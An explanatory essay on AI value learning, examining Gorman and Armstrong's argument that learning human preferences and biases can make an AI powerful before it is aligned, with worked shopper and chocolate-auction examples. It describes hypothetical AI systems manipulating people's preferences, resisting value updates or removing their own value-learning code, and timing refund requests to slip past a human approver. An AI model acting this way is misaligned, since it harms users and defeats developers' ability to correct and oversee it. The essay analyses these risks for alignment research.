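# How learning human values can make an AI powerful before it is aligned, and what to tell it about people

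## Preferences, biases and behaviour: what an AI can learn about a person

Value learning is the practice of having an AI system infer what people want from data, instead of having programmers write it in. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, and it is appealing because nobody has managed to write those values down completely. The data include what people buy, what they click on, what they say they want and where they make mistakes. An AI that studies such data may therefore also learn how people will react to things and which of their habits work against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, treat this by-product as a hazard in its own right, because it could make an AI powerful before anyone has aligned it.

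A shopper may want to save money and still, most weeks, buy a chocolate bar in the queue for the till. Asked at home, the shopper would rather have kept the money. There is some evidence that placement affects purchases in this way. Ejlerskov, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *Supermarket policies on less-healthy food at checkouts*, followed nine British supermarket chains, six of which introduced rules on sweets, chocolate and crisps at their tills. Take-home purchases of small packets immediately fell 17.3 per cent below the expected level. The estimate for a year later was similar but did not hold up in robustness checks, and the data did not record where in the shop people had picked up the packets. In October 2022, an English law restricted unhealthy products at entrances and aisle ends as well as at tills. The restricted products then fell from 20 to 19 of every 100 items sold, according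 to the University of Leeds' *Positive impact of supermarket junk food restrictions revealed*, although one of the three retailers analysed showed no significant change. These effects are modest, but presumably they occurred without any change in how much people liked chocolate.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) provides a notation for separating three parts of the shopper's case that ordinary speech runs together. A reward function, R, describes what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A policy, π, lists what the person would do in every situation. The planner, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so π = p(R). Suppose that buying the chocolate scores −0.2 for the shopper and walking past it scores 0.1 (these are invented figures that include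 later regret in the score for buying). A perfect planner for the shopper would output "walk past". The shopper's actual planner favours whatever is within reach during a dull wait, so it outputs "buy". A systematic shortfall of this kind is a bias. Gorman and Armstrong prefer the word "irrationality", which they define as the planner's deviation from a perfectly rational one.

A policy in this sense covers situations that have never come up. When the supermarket moves the chocolate to a distant aisle, the shopper's policy does not change, because it already covered that layout. A manager who knew only the policy could therefore pick the layout that sold the most, without knowing what the shopper wanted from life. A manager who knew only the reward function might think of offering a savings account, but would find the chocolate sales puzzling. One who knew only the bias would expect batteries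 to sell in the queue as well. Anyone who has R and p can work out π by applying p to R. Gorman and Armstrong also assume that p and π together give R, though they concede that the formal definitions do not guarantee it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that neither R nor p can be worked out from π alone.

### How an AI infers what someone wants

The obvious alternative to learning human values is to write the reward function by hand. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) examines Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures, then have a powerful system maximise the happiness recognised. The system would score highest by filling the world with animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a flaw that Hibbard later acknowledged. Adding rules does not help much. If the faces must be human, the system could drug people, and if drugs are banned,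 it could stimulate their brains directly, because it is still maximising the same count.

Daniel Dewey proposed a way round this in 2011, which the online forum LessWrong summarises on its *Value Learning* reference page. The agent has a pool of candidate utility functions (here, reward functions), each with a probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected value across the pool. Suppose a shopping assistant is 70 per cent sure that our shopper values the money more, so that a chocolate bar counts as −1, and 30 per cent sure of the reverse, so that it counts as +1. Recommending the bar is worth 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, so the assistant doesn't recommend it until new evidence shifts the probabilities. Practical methods differ in what they count as evidence and how they interpret it.

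Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and trains a system to collect as much reward as possible. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the inverse method with an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. A robot that copied the expert's turns would have no guidance on a street the expert never drove down. The inverse method estimates how much the expert cares about features of a route, such as length or traffic, computes the best behaviour under that estimate, compares it with the demonstrations, corrects the estimate and repeats. The result can transfer to new places, and it can even let the machine outperform the person it learned from. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions the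 method's success in guiding self-driving vehicles through unfamiliar scenes, and also the persistent problem that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

To get any answer at all, the method has to assume something about the planner. As *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes it, the usual assumption is that people act effectively to get what they value. Most researchers soften this by allowing for random error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c grows with its expected utility:

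P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose our shopper buys the chocolate on 40 visits out of 50. The odds are four to one, so β times the difference in utility between buying and not buying equals ln 4, or about 1.39. A larger β makes the difference smaller, but it stays positive for every positive β, so the method implies that the shopper wants the chocolate. Random error can explain an occasional lapse, but not lapses on four visits out of five. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues for the general point that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference.

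Developers can train an AI on human ratings or comparisons instead of observed behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters typically see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the preferred answers tend to score higher, and then train the AI to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and adjusts the AI on the comparisons themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that both methods share the assumption of inverse reinforcement learning that a reward or utility function models people's preferences well. The Boltzmann formula commonly links the scores to the raters' choices. With the formula's β parameter at 1, an answer worth one unit more than its rival should win 73 per cent of the comparisons; with β at 5, it should win over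 99 per cent. These methods therefore cannot distinguish a rater with a steady weakness for flattery from one who values flattery.

Labels can also leave out the cases that would show what the raters mean. Soares retells a parable about a classifier that learned to spot tanks hidden in woods but failed on new photographs, because the training pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without tanks on a sunny day. Similarly, if raters label happy people as good but never label a happy-looking puppet as worthless, the labels don't distinguish happy people from things that only look happy.

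Developers can also train an AI on a written statement of values, often called a constitution or a model specification, that sets out how the AI should behave and sometimes why. The AI may read the document as training text, use it to criticise and rewrite its own answers, or learn from the grades of a second model that applies the document in place of a human rater. Unlike a record of purchases, a text can give reasons and cover cases that nobody has demonstrated. But it is short compared with the range of situations it has to govern. For example, "I want to save fifty pounds a month" doesn't settle whether a friend's birthday cake is an exception, so the AI has to decide that from whatever else it knows about people.

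### What people say and what they do

Economists have argued about the same kinds of evidence for much longer. Stated preferences are the ones people report, and revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from their choices. If a shopper buys one basket of goods and could have afforded another, the observer records the chosen basket as at least as good as the other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. Companies have their own reasons to favour revealed preferences. Gorman and Armstrong recall that Netflix once held a prize competition based on customers' DVD ratings, but found engagement, and later retention, more useful for its business.

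A preference is a state of mind, and many things can keep a person's choices from reflecting it. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions under which choices are a poor guide to a person's actual interests: the person accepts a default, the problem is complicated, the person has little experience, a seller has tried to influence the choice, or the costs and benefits come at different times.

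Default options can greatly change what people choose. *Defined Contribution Pensions* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2002) studied three large American companies that began enrolling new staff automatically in the workplace retirement plan, with the right to opt out. Before the change, between 26 and 43 per cent of employees were in the plan six months after being hired; afterwards, between 86 and 96 per cent were. If both sets of figures revealed employees' preferences, we would have to conclude that most employees did not want the plan and that nearly all of them did. Behavioural research has found many such patterns, and *Debiasing or regularisation?* notes that they depend on features of the situation that cannot plausibly matter to anyone's welfare.

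A person's revealed preferences can depend on when they choose. Beshears and colleagues give the example of an investment that requires giving up 4 units of satisfaction and returns 6 one period later, for someone who gives everything in the future half weight. When this person plans well ahead, both figures are halved, and the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1. On the day itself, the loss counts in full while the gain is still halved, so the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1. This person will always choose to save next month and never this month. Both are real choices, and we cannot tell from the record of choices alone which to honour.

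An AI can ask people what they want, but their answers can be unclear. Choi and colleagues surveyed employees at a food company, received 195 usable replies, and checked them against payroll records. Of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little. Of those 68, 24 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and 3 of the 24 did so within four months. It is hard to say what the other 21 wanted, and the researchers admit that the meaning of "too little" is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two readings of such answers. They may be another form of behaviour, influenced by a wish for privacy or status, or they may be reports from people with privileged access to their own minds, in which case false answers are difficult to explain.

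Still, the answers were informative. Those who said they saved too little were putting aside 5.8 per cent of their pay, against 9.0 per cent among those who called their rate about right. Beshears and colleagues conclude that self-reports deserve some weight but should not be taken at face value, and that a successful model of human decisions should explain both what people do and what they say. This is sensible advice, but whatever explains why 24 people plan to act and only 3 do is a fact about those people, so an AI that reconciles people's words with their deeds also learns where they are weak.

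### Power and alignment

Gorman and Armstrong call an AI powerful if it knows how to affect the world to a great extent. But a system without access to the outside world may know how to change it and still be unable to, so power here means the ability to change the world, including by predicting and influencing people. An AI is aligned if it aims at what people want or, in Gorman and Armstrong's formal version, if it aims to maximise R for all humans. This definition doesn't settle what to do when people's wants conflict, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that preferences are basic at all, arguing that people construct them from reasons and values. Gorman and Armstrong use "preferences" and "values" interchangeably. The question of power and alignment arises even with a single shopper.

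An AI must know what people want in order to aim for it, but it can have that knowledge without aiming for it. A supermarket manager may learn from loyalty-card data that our shopper is trying to save, and still leave the chocolate where it is. Soares gives the example of people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but feel no duty to serve its ends, and an AI could understand its designers in the same way.

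It is still unclear how likely that is. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that an AI can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it, but argues that current systems grasp such concepts so early in training that the concepts are more likely to shape their motives. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) raises a difficulty for this view. A system that learns facts can be indifferent to how they turn out, but a system that learns values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to adopt new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the learning process.

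Knowing a person's policy or biases is therefore useful to an AI whatever its goals are, but knowing the person's preferences contributes to alignment only if the AI pursues them. Does learning about people increase an AI's power sooner than it improves its alignment? Can developers change that by choosing which information the AI receives?

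## Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a policy alone does not reveal what a person wants, even when the AI knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action.

The AI has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy π. For the shopper, one such pair is a wish to save and a weakness for whatever is within reach. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it receives. In the shopper's case, this planner buys chocolate whether the reward function is a wish to save money or a loathing of chocolate. Watching the shopper therefore rules out no reward functions. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that outputs π for at least one reward function remains possible.

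Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are milder. For example, behaviour cannot reveal whether someone's rewards are all twice as large, but this does not matter because doubling them leaves the person's ranking of options unchanged. Others disappear once an observer has watched a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. More environments do not remove the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how rational a person is, because the person's policy already specifies what they would do in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

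A wrong guess can be expensive. The regret of an AI's policy is the best total reward that any policy could obtain minus the total that the AI's policy obtains:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, the paper shows that whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Suppose, for example, that under R the best available policy totals 10 and the worst totals −10, and that no reward function produces a wider gap. An AI whose policy totals 4 has a regret of 6. If the person's true reward function is −R, the same policy totals −4 while the best one totals 10, so the regret is 14. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. This worst-case bound treats every reward function as possible. The obvious fix is to treat some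 as more likely than others.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Its most general formal version measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory. We might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward function is also the sensible one.

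Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy whatever and that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

- **(p_π, 0).** The reward function is zero everywhere, and an indifferent planner outputs π regardless. The shopper wants nothing and buys chocolate anyway.
- **(p_g, R_π).** The reward function gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The shopper wants to do exactly what the shopper does.
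- **(−p_g, −R_π).** Both parts of the greedy pair change sign. The shopper wants to avoid every action that the shopper takes, and picks the worst option each time.

An AI would have no reason to do anything for the first shopper, would count the second shopper's chocolate as a complete success, and would treat everything the third shopper did as a mistake.

All three pairs are nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be. Applying p to R in any fitting pair produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A little extra code is enough to turn the policy into any of the three pairs. If the policy took a million bits to describe and the extra code a few hundred, the three pairs would be within several hundred bits of the simplest fitting pair. Penalising slow programs does not help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. Some people have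 suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude these three pairs, but probably not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in others.

The sensible pair has to contain much more information. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair has to specify how much of each offer reflects anchoring and how much reflects the person's values, and do the same for every other bias in every situation. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and one person's assessment of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that the sensible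 pair is more complex than the three absurd ones. They call this a conjecture, and the arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

Favouring simpler explanations also does little to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, produces the policy p would produce for the negative of that function. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and adding the two minus signs takes very little code. Every sensible account of the shopper therefore has an opposite that is about as complex and predicts the same behaviour. In the opposite account, the shopper wants to waste money but is systematically bad at it, and wasting money at the till is one of the rare times they succeed.

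### Six explanations for one set of bids

Armstrong's example of a chocolate auction makes the missing information easy to count. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. One bidder values their favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each sale, the announcer mentions either 60 or 0 at random, then describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). Because of anchoring, the bidder offers €10 more after hearing 60 and €10 less after hearing 0.

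| Announcement | Bid if the person prefers milk | Bid if the person prefers dark |
|---|---|---|
| 60, "sweet" | €50 | €40 |
| 0, "sweet" | €30 | €20 |
| 60, "sour" | €40 | €50 |
| 0, "sour" | €20 | €30 |

If these were the only two possibilities, a single bid for milk chocolate after hearing 60 would settle the matter. But the person might have no anchoring bias and simply enjoy naming numbers close to one just heard, a pleasure worth €10. The words could matter too. "Sweet" sounds pleasant and "sour" does not, which might add €10 to a bid for milk and take €10 off a bid for dark. This could be a bias, or the person might really enjoy chocolate more when it comes with a nicer description. Six combinations produce exactly the bids in the "prefers milk" column:

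| Biases | What the person wants | Bid for milk after hearing 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Milk; naming nearby numbers | 40 + 10 |
| Anchoring | Milk | 40 + 10 |
| Description | Dark; naming nearby numbers | 30 + 10 + 10 |
| Anchoring and description | Dark | 30 + 10 + 10 |
| None | Dark; naming nearby numbers; nice descriptions | 30 + 10 + 10 |
| Anchoring | Dark; nice descriptions | 30 + 10 + 10 |

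Picking one of six equally plausible explanations takes about 2.6 bits of information (log₂ 6), which is between two and three yes-or-no answers. The bids provide none of this information. An AI choosing an unlabelled bar to give this person would find that two of the explanations favour milk and four favour dark.

Another experiment can help only if we already assume something about what people want. Suppose we let the person choose the number that the announcer mentions. Someone who enjoys naming nearby numbers should choose 0, so that they can enjoy naming a low price. Someone who knows about their own anchoring should choose the amount they would have bid anyway, so that the anchor has no effect, and someone unaware of it might choose at random. But if the person chooses their own valuation, they could still be an unbiased person who also enjoys announcing their own valuation when asked.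 This sounds contrived only because we already assume that people want money for what it buys and regard a stray number as irrelevant. Similarly, replacing "sour" with "full-bodied" is a useful test only for an experimenter who knows which words sound pleasant. Asking the person directly has the same limitation, because an answer is also an action, and some planner will produce the answer "I prefer milk" from a preference for dark.

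### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation cannot supply them. The Boltzmann formula contains one, because it treats departures from the best option as random error. Another is that a number mentioned by chance has no bearing on what chocolate is worth. In the auction, this would rule out the three explanations in which the person enjoys naming nearby numbers. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* considers a much broader assumption, in which an AI is told to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. That might be enough for an AI that already understands human concepts.

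People routinely make such assumptions when they judge what others want and where others make mistakes. Their judgements often agree, which suggests that they share premises they did not get from observation. Philosophers have tried to state these premises, for instance by asking what a person would endorse after reflection, but their proposals remain vague and disputed.

Looking inside the person's head might reduce the number of assumptions needed. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting as if he had that hand. Alice calls, so whoever has the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The same action is consistent with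 two opposite reward functions. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to trust that a variable called "Alice's cards" represents Alice's cards, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.

The choice of assumptions matters even more once the AI can act on the person. If an advertisement gets the shopper to buy gadgets, the shopper may be rational and now want gadgets, or the advertisement may have overridden a continuing wish to save. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI may gain by manipulating people even if it gives the first explanation a low probability. Suppose the shopper's life scores 5 if the AI leaves the shopper alone. With a craving for gadgets, that life would score 20 by the new standard and 4 by the old one. An AI that gives the new standard a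 10 per cent chance of being right calculates an expected score of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 from creating the craving, which is more than 5.

### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 that the sensible pair might be the simplest after all. The absurd pairs are short because a program can build them from the policy. But the program must first generate the policy, and the shortest way to do that might be to start from the person's actual wants and actual planner. The absurd pairs would then consist of the sensible pair plus some extra code. The complexity of human biases does not count against this, because what matters is whether there is a simpler way to generate the same behaviour.

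Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions. They could replace their theory with an absurd one that has empty initial conditions and a single law saying that this exact history happens. Few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

The first objection seems right that the formal results do not show the sensible pair to be more complex than its rivals. Armstrong replied that a sensible pair determines how far the person falls short in almost every situation, and that nobody has found a simple way to calculate this from the policy. That is some evidence for the conjecture, but people have often failed to find simple methods that did exist.

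Armstrong's answer about physics is stronger. If physicists had unlimited data and computing power, they could predict everything that happens, and their problem would be solved. But an AI that could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide what to do for them. According to *preferences as an instinctive stance*, we ascribe preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists also want to know what would have happened under different conditions, and an absurd theory is no use for that. However, a person's policy already specifies what they would do in hypothetical situations. Kokotajlo still suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, partly because the simplest account of a brain may not divide into a planner and a reward function.

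The reversed reward function is a problem even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. The sensible pair would then be shorter than its twin by only two minus signs. If the two signs together took ten bits, and each extra bit halved an explanation's probability, the sensible pair would be about a thousand times as likely. But which pair needs the minus signs depends on the programming language. In a language built around minimising costs instead of maximising rewards, the sensible pair would need them.

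Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their own results also depend on the language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages to describe. They therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the absurd pairs are short, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But a designer who picked a language because it made the right answer short would already have to know the right answer, and the choice of language would then contain the normative assumption. The theorem therefore still holds, and simplicity alone gives no neutral way to exclude the reversed reward function. The stronger claim, that simplicity would favour absurd explanations over the sensible one, is still unproved.

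### What remains uncertain when the planner is known

Even if developers find good normative assumptions and know how the person plans, the data may only narrow the reward function down to a set of candidates. The reward function is then called partially identifiable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large that set is and how much it matters. If the person follows the Boltzmann formula, every remaining candidate ranks all policies in the same order, so the ambiguity does no harm. This holds only in the environment where the AI observed the person, and only if the AI discounts the future as the person does.

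Suppose the shopper weights each future step at 0.9 times the step before, and we alter the shopper's true reward function by adding 9 points for joining a queue and subtracting 10 for leaving it one step later. At the moment of joining, the later loss is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so the changes cancel and the shopper's behaviour stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data on behaviour removes this kind of ambiguity. But an AI that used the altered function with a weight of 0.5 would gain 9 − 5 = 4 extra points each time the shopper joined a queue, so it would have a reason to make the shopper queue for nothing. A much smaller difference in weights can be just as harmful, because the bonus and penalty can be scaled up to any size. If they are 9,000 and 10,000, an AI with a weight of 0.89 gains 100 points per queue.

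Mistakes about the person can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the error in the inferred reward function can reach half of the maximum on their scale, which they describe as very large. The same is true of mistakes about how the world responds to actions. However, an AI that assumes the Boltzmann formula can have the wrong value of β and still identify the best course of action for anyone who takes the best option more often than any other. Our shopper, who bought the chocolate on 40 visits out of 50, does not meet that condition. In a later paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) extend the analysis to people like the investor who always plans to save next month, and conclude that the method may not adequately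 characterise what such people want.

Skalse and Abate show that if the data leave too many candidates for some purpose, adding a rule for choosing among them, such as Occam's razor, does not make the data sufficient. They require the rule to succeed whatever the true reward function is, so a rule that worked for most people would still fail. A good fit also does not show that the assumptions were right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some chance can be described as maximum-entropy behaviour, which is closely related to Boltzmann rationality, and the reward function this implies need not be the person's own.

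Still, the methods can work well where the assumptions are roughly true. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how Google Maps used data from 110 million trips to estimate the weight travellers give to traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. People choosing a route presumably have few motives to act against their own interests. Economists rely on similar assumptions. In one study, they inferred Danish households' preferences from cars bought under one of the world's highest car taxes, then used those preferences to predict the effects of a lower tax with almost no precedent in the data.

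Developers can also supply the missing information. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. On simulated robot tasks, the network inferred the goal about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor, provided they were of the same kind as those in training. The experimenters knew the rewards because they had set the goals. To make similar training data from the shopper's receipts, someone would first have to decide which purchases were mistakes.

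## The argument that power comes before alignment

An AI that watches people can learn what they will do without learning which of their actions are mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong build on this to argue that an AI learning human values may become powerful before it becomes aligned. Their argument has five premises:

1. An AI can aim at what people want only if it knows what they want (R).
2. Knowing what people would do (π) gives an AI power over them.
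3. Learning what people want, or what their biases are, reveals much of what they would do.
4. Learning what people would do does not reveal what they want.
5. Developers supply the missing normative assumptions piece by piece, through trial and error.

It follows that an AI can be powerful while it is still misaligned, though the premises do not establish how often this will happen. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI may need to know most or all human preferences before anyone deploys it without restrictions. They apply the argument to an AI that its developers are still teaching, and to one with other goals and limited means.

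### An AI that is still learning

In the first case the developers mean to build an aligned AI, but they cannot write down every normative assumption in advance, partly because people are unaware of many of their own. Some assumptions concern how people read one another, such as that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry and that this is bad. Others cover how to settle conflicts within one person, for instance by ranking moral values above tastes, or how to extend preferences to situations nobody has faced. Programmers may also add assumptions without noticing when they correct an "obvious" error in the data. So the developers try some assumptions, let the AI learn from behaviour, see what it does, and revise the assumptions.

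Suppose the developers of a shopping assistant assume that people want whatever they buy regularly, so the assistant arranges a weekly delivery of chocolate for a shopper. The shopper complains, and the developers prepare an update that treats regret as a sign of a mistake. By then the assistant has spent months learning which offers the shopper accepts, and at what times and prices. That knowledge is accurate whether or not the chocolate was a mistake.

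The assistant may also have a reason to avoid the update. Suppose that, on its present assumptions, a week with chocolate scores 10 and a week without it scores 4. The update will end the deliveries, so an assistant that judges the update by those assumptions expects to lose 6 points a week. More generally, Soares writes that a system able to remove the part of itself that learns values might do so if it predicts that more training would lower its ratings of the outcomes it now rates highest. Developers could lock that part of the code, but the lock is hard to rely on once the system can model and modify itself. A shopping assistant could do little about its update, but a system that understood its developers as well as the assistant understands the shopper might persuade them that it didn't need one.

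A value learner has good reason to welcome correction, but that reason applies more to new evidence than to new rules for interpreting it. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for an online reading group, gives the example of an owner who calls some actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence about what it cares about, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the evidence less reliable. But an assistant that is certain that regular purchases reveal what people want can accept every complaint as data and still treat the developers' new rule as an error. To accept the rule, it would have to be uncertain about its normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong also cite a proof that algorithms which learn a goal while pursuing it can have incentives to manipulate the learning.

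### An AI with other goals

In the second case the AI has goals of its own, and people rely on its limits to keep them safe. It may only be able to exchange messages, or only to choose which video to show next. It may be one agent among many in an economy, as companies are now, or it may not be very intelligent. The better it predicts how people will respond, the more easily it can gain influence and remove those limits.

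Suppose a company lets an AI handle customers' complaints but requires an employee to approve every refund. If the AI has learned that one employee approves everything after four o'clock, it can get any refund approved by waiting until then, without breaking a rule.

The premises about normative assumptions are irrelevant to an AI that has other goals. Nobody is aligning such an AI, so the question of whether power comes before alignment does not arise, and all the danger comes from what it can predict. Better normative assumptions would shorten the dangerous period for an AI in training, but they would not make an AI with other goals any safer.

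### Bostrom's timing problem

An earlier form of the argument appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Bostrom considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language contains the term "happiness", and defining it in other human terms only postpones the problem, because the definition must eventually be written as mathematical operations and locations in a computer's memory. The AI might instead acquire the concept as it learns. But *Superintelligence 20*, from the same series of notes, quotes Bostrom's point that an unintelligent agent may be unable to represent any human value, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist attempts to change its motives. The developers therefore have to install the values after the AI can represent them and before it can resist.

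The notes suggest that leaving the AI switched off for safety until it is intelligent enough wouldn't work, because it needs to interact with the world for a time to gain the necessary concepts, and it is already pursuing some goal during that time. One of Bostrom's proposals is to give the AI a temporary goal and replace it with the intended goal once the AI has the concepts to understand the new one. The replacement must happen before the AI can prevent it.

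In a paper from the same year, *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom describes the difficulty as a shortage of goals that are both safe and possible to install. Programmers could tell an early AI to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, but a superintelligence with that goal would probably be dangerous. A goal such as doing what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer might turn out well, but nobody could write it in code.

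Giving the AI the right goal in time may not be enough, because its understanding of the world keeps changing. In Soares's example, programmers train a system to produce diamond by labelling outcomes with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system later develops a better theory of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it doesn't recognise a nucleus with six protons as carbon, it finds no diamond in any outcome the new theory describes and becomes indifferent between those outcomes. Its actions then depend on the tiny probability that the new theory is wrong and basic carbon atoms exist somewhere. An AI's concepts of human values could likewise stop matching anything in its theory of the world.

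Part of Bostrom's problem has become easier, because present language models can discuss happiness at length without being superintelligent. Developers don't have to wait for a superintelligence to have an AI that can represent the concept, but they still have to make the AI act on it while they can correct mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong's version of the argument does not depend on AI being slow to understand human values. In Bostrom's account, an AI's power comes from its intelligence, whatever makes that intelligence grow. Gorman and Armstrong add that the lessons about human values are themselves a source of power.

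### How much do preferences and behaviour reveal about each other?

Gorman and Armstrong say that the worst case would be one in which biases are easy to exploit, behaviour is easy to deduce from preferences, and preferences are hard to deduce from behaviour. They support the last part with an inequality:

H(R,p) > H(π)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In general, H is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each one. The inequality means that there is more uncertainty about a person's preferences and planner together than about their policy. This seems to imply that preferences reveal more about behaviour than behaviour reveals about preferences. We can check this by hand using the small chocolate auction in *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*.

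A simpler version of the example leaves out the anchoring numbers and keeps only the description bias, which raises bids for milk by €10 and lowers bids for dark by €10. In this version, half of all bidders prefer milk, and half have the bias, independently of which they prefer.

| What the person wants | Description bias | Bid for milk | Bid for dark | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | No | €40 | €30 | 1/4 |
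| Dark | No | €30 | €40 | 1/4 |
| Milk | Yes | €50 | €20 | 1/4 |
| Dark | Yes | €40 | €30 | 1/4 |

The four combinations of preference and planner are equally likely, so H(R,p) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. But there are only three policies, because an unbiased person who prefers milk and a biased person who prefers dark make the same bids, €40 and €30. That policy has probability ½ and the other two have probability ¼ each, so H(π) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is half a bit less than H(R,p), so the inequality holds.

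Suppose an AI learns the person's whole policy. Before that, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about the preference. Half the time the bids are €40 and €30, and the AI remains completely unsure. The other half of the time, the bids reveal the preference. On average half a bit of uncertainty remains, so the policy provides half a bit of information about the preference.

Now suppose instead that the AI knows the preference and wants to predict the bids. Its uncertainty about the policy starts at 1.5 bits. If the person prefers milk, the bids are equally likely to be €40 and €30 or €50 and €20, so 1 bit remains. The same is true if the person prefers dark, so knowing the preference also gives the AI half a bit of information about the policy.

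The two amounts agree because the information that one quantity carries about another is always the same in both directions. In the auction, knowing the behaviour removes half of the uncertainty about the preference, whereas knowing the preference removes only a third of the uncertainty about behaviour. The inequality therefore shows that an AI which knows a person's policy still lacks something, not that preferences reveal more about behaviour than the reverse.

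This also weakens the premise that learning what people want reveals much of what they would do, since it may reveal little where biases are strong. Gorman and Armstrong's argument is stronger for an AI that already knows the biases. In the auction, an AI that knows whether the person has the description bias can predict both bids as soon as it learns the preference, so it cannot learn the preference without also learning the policy.

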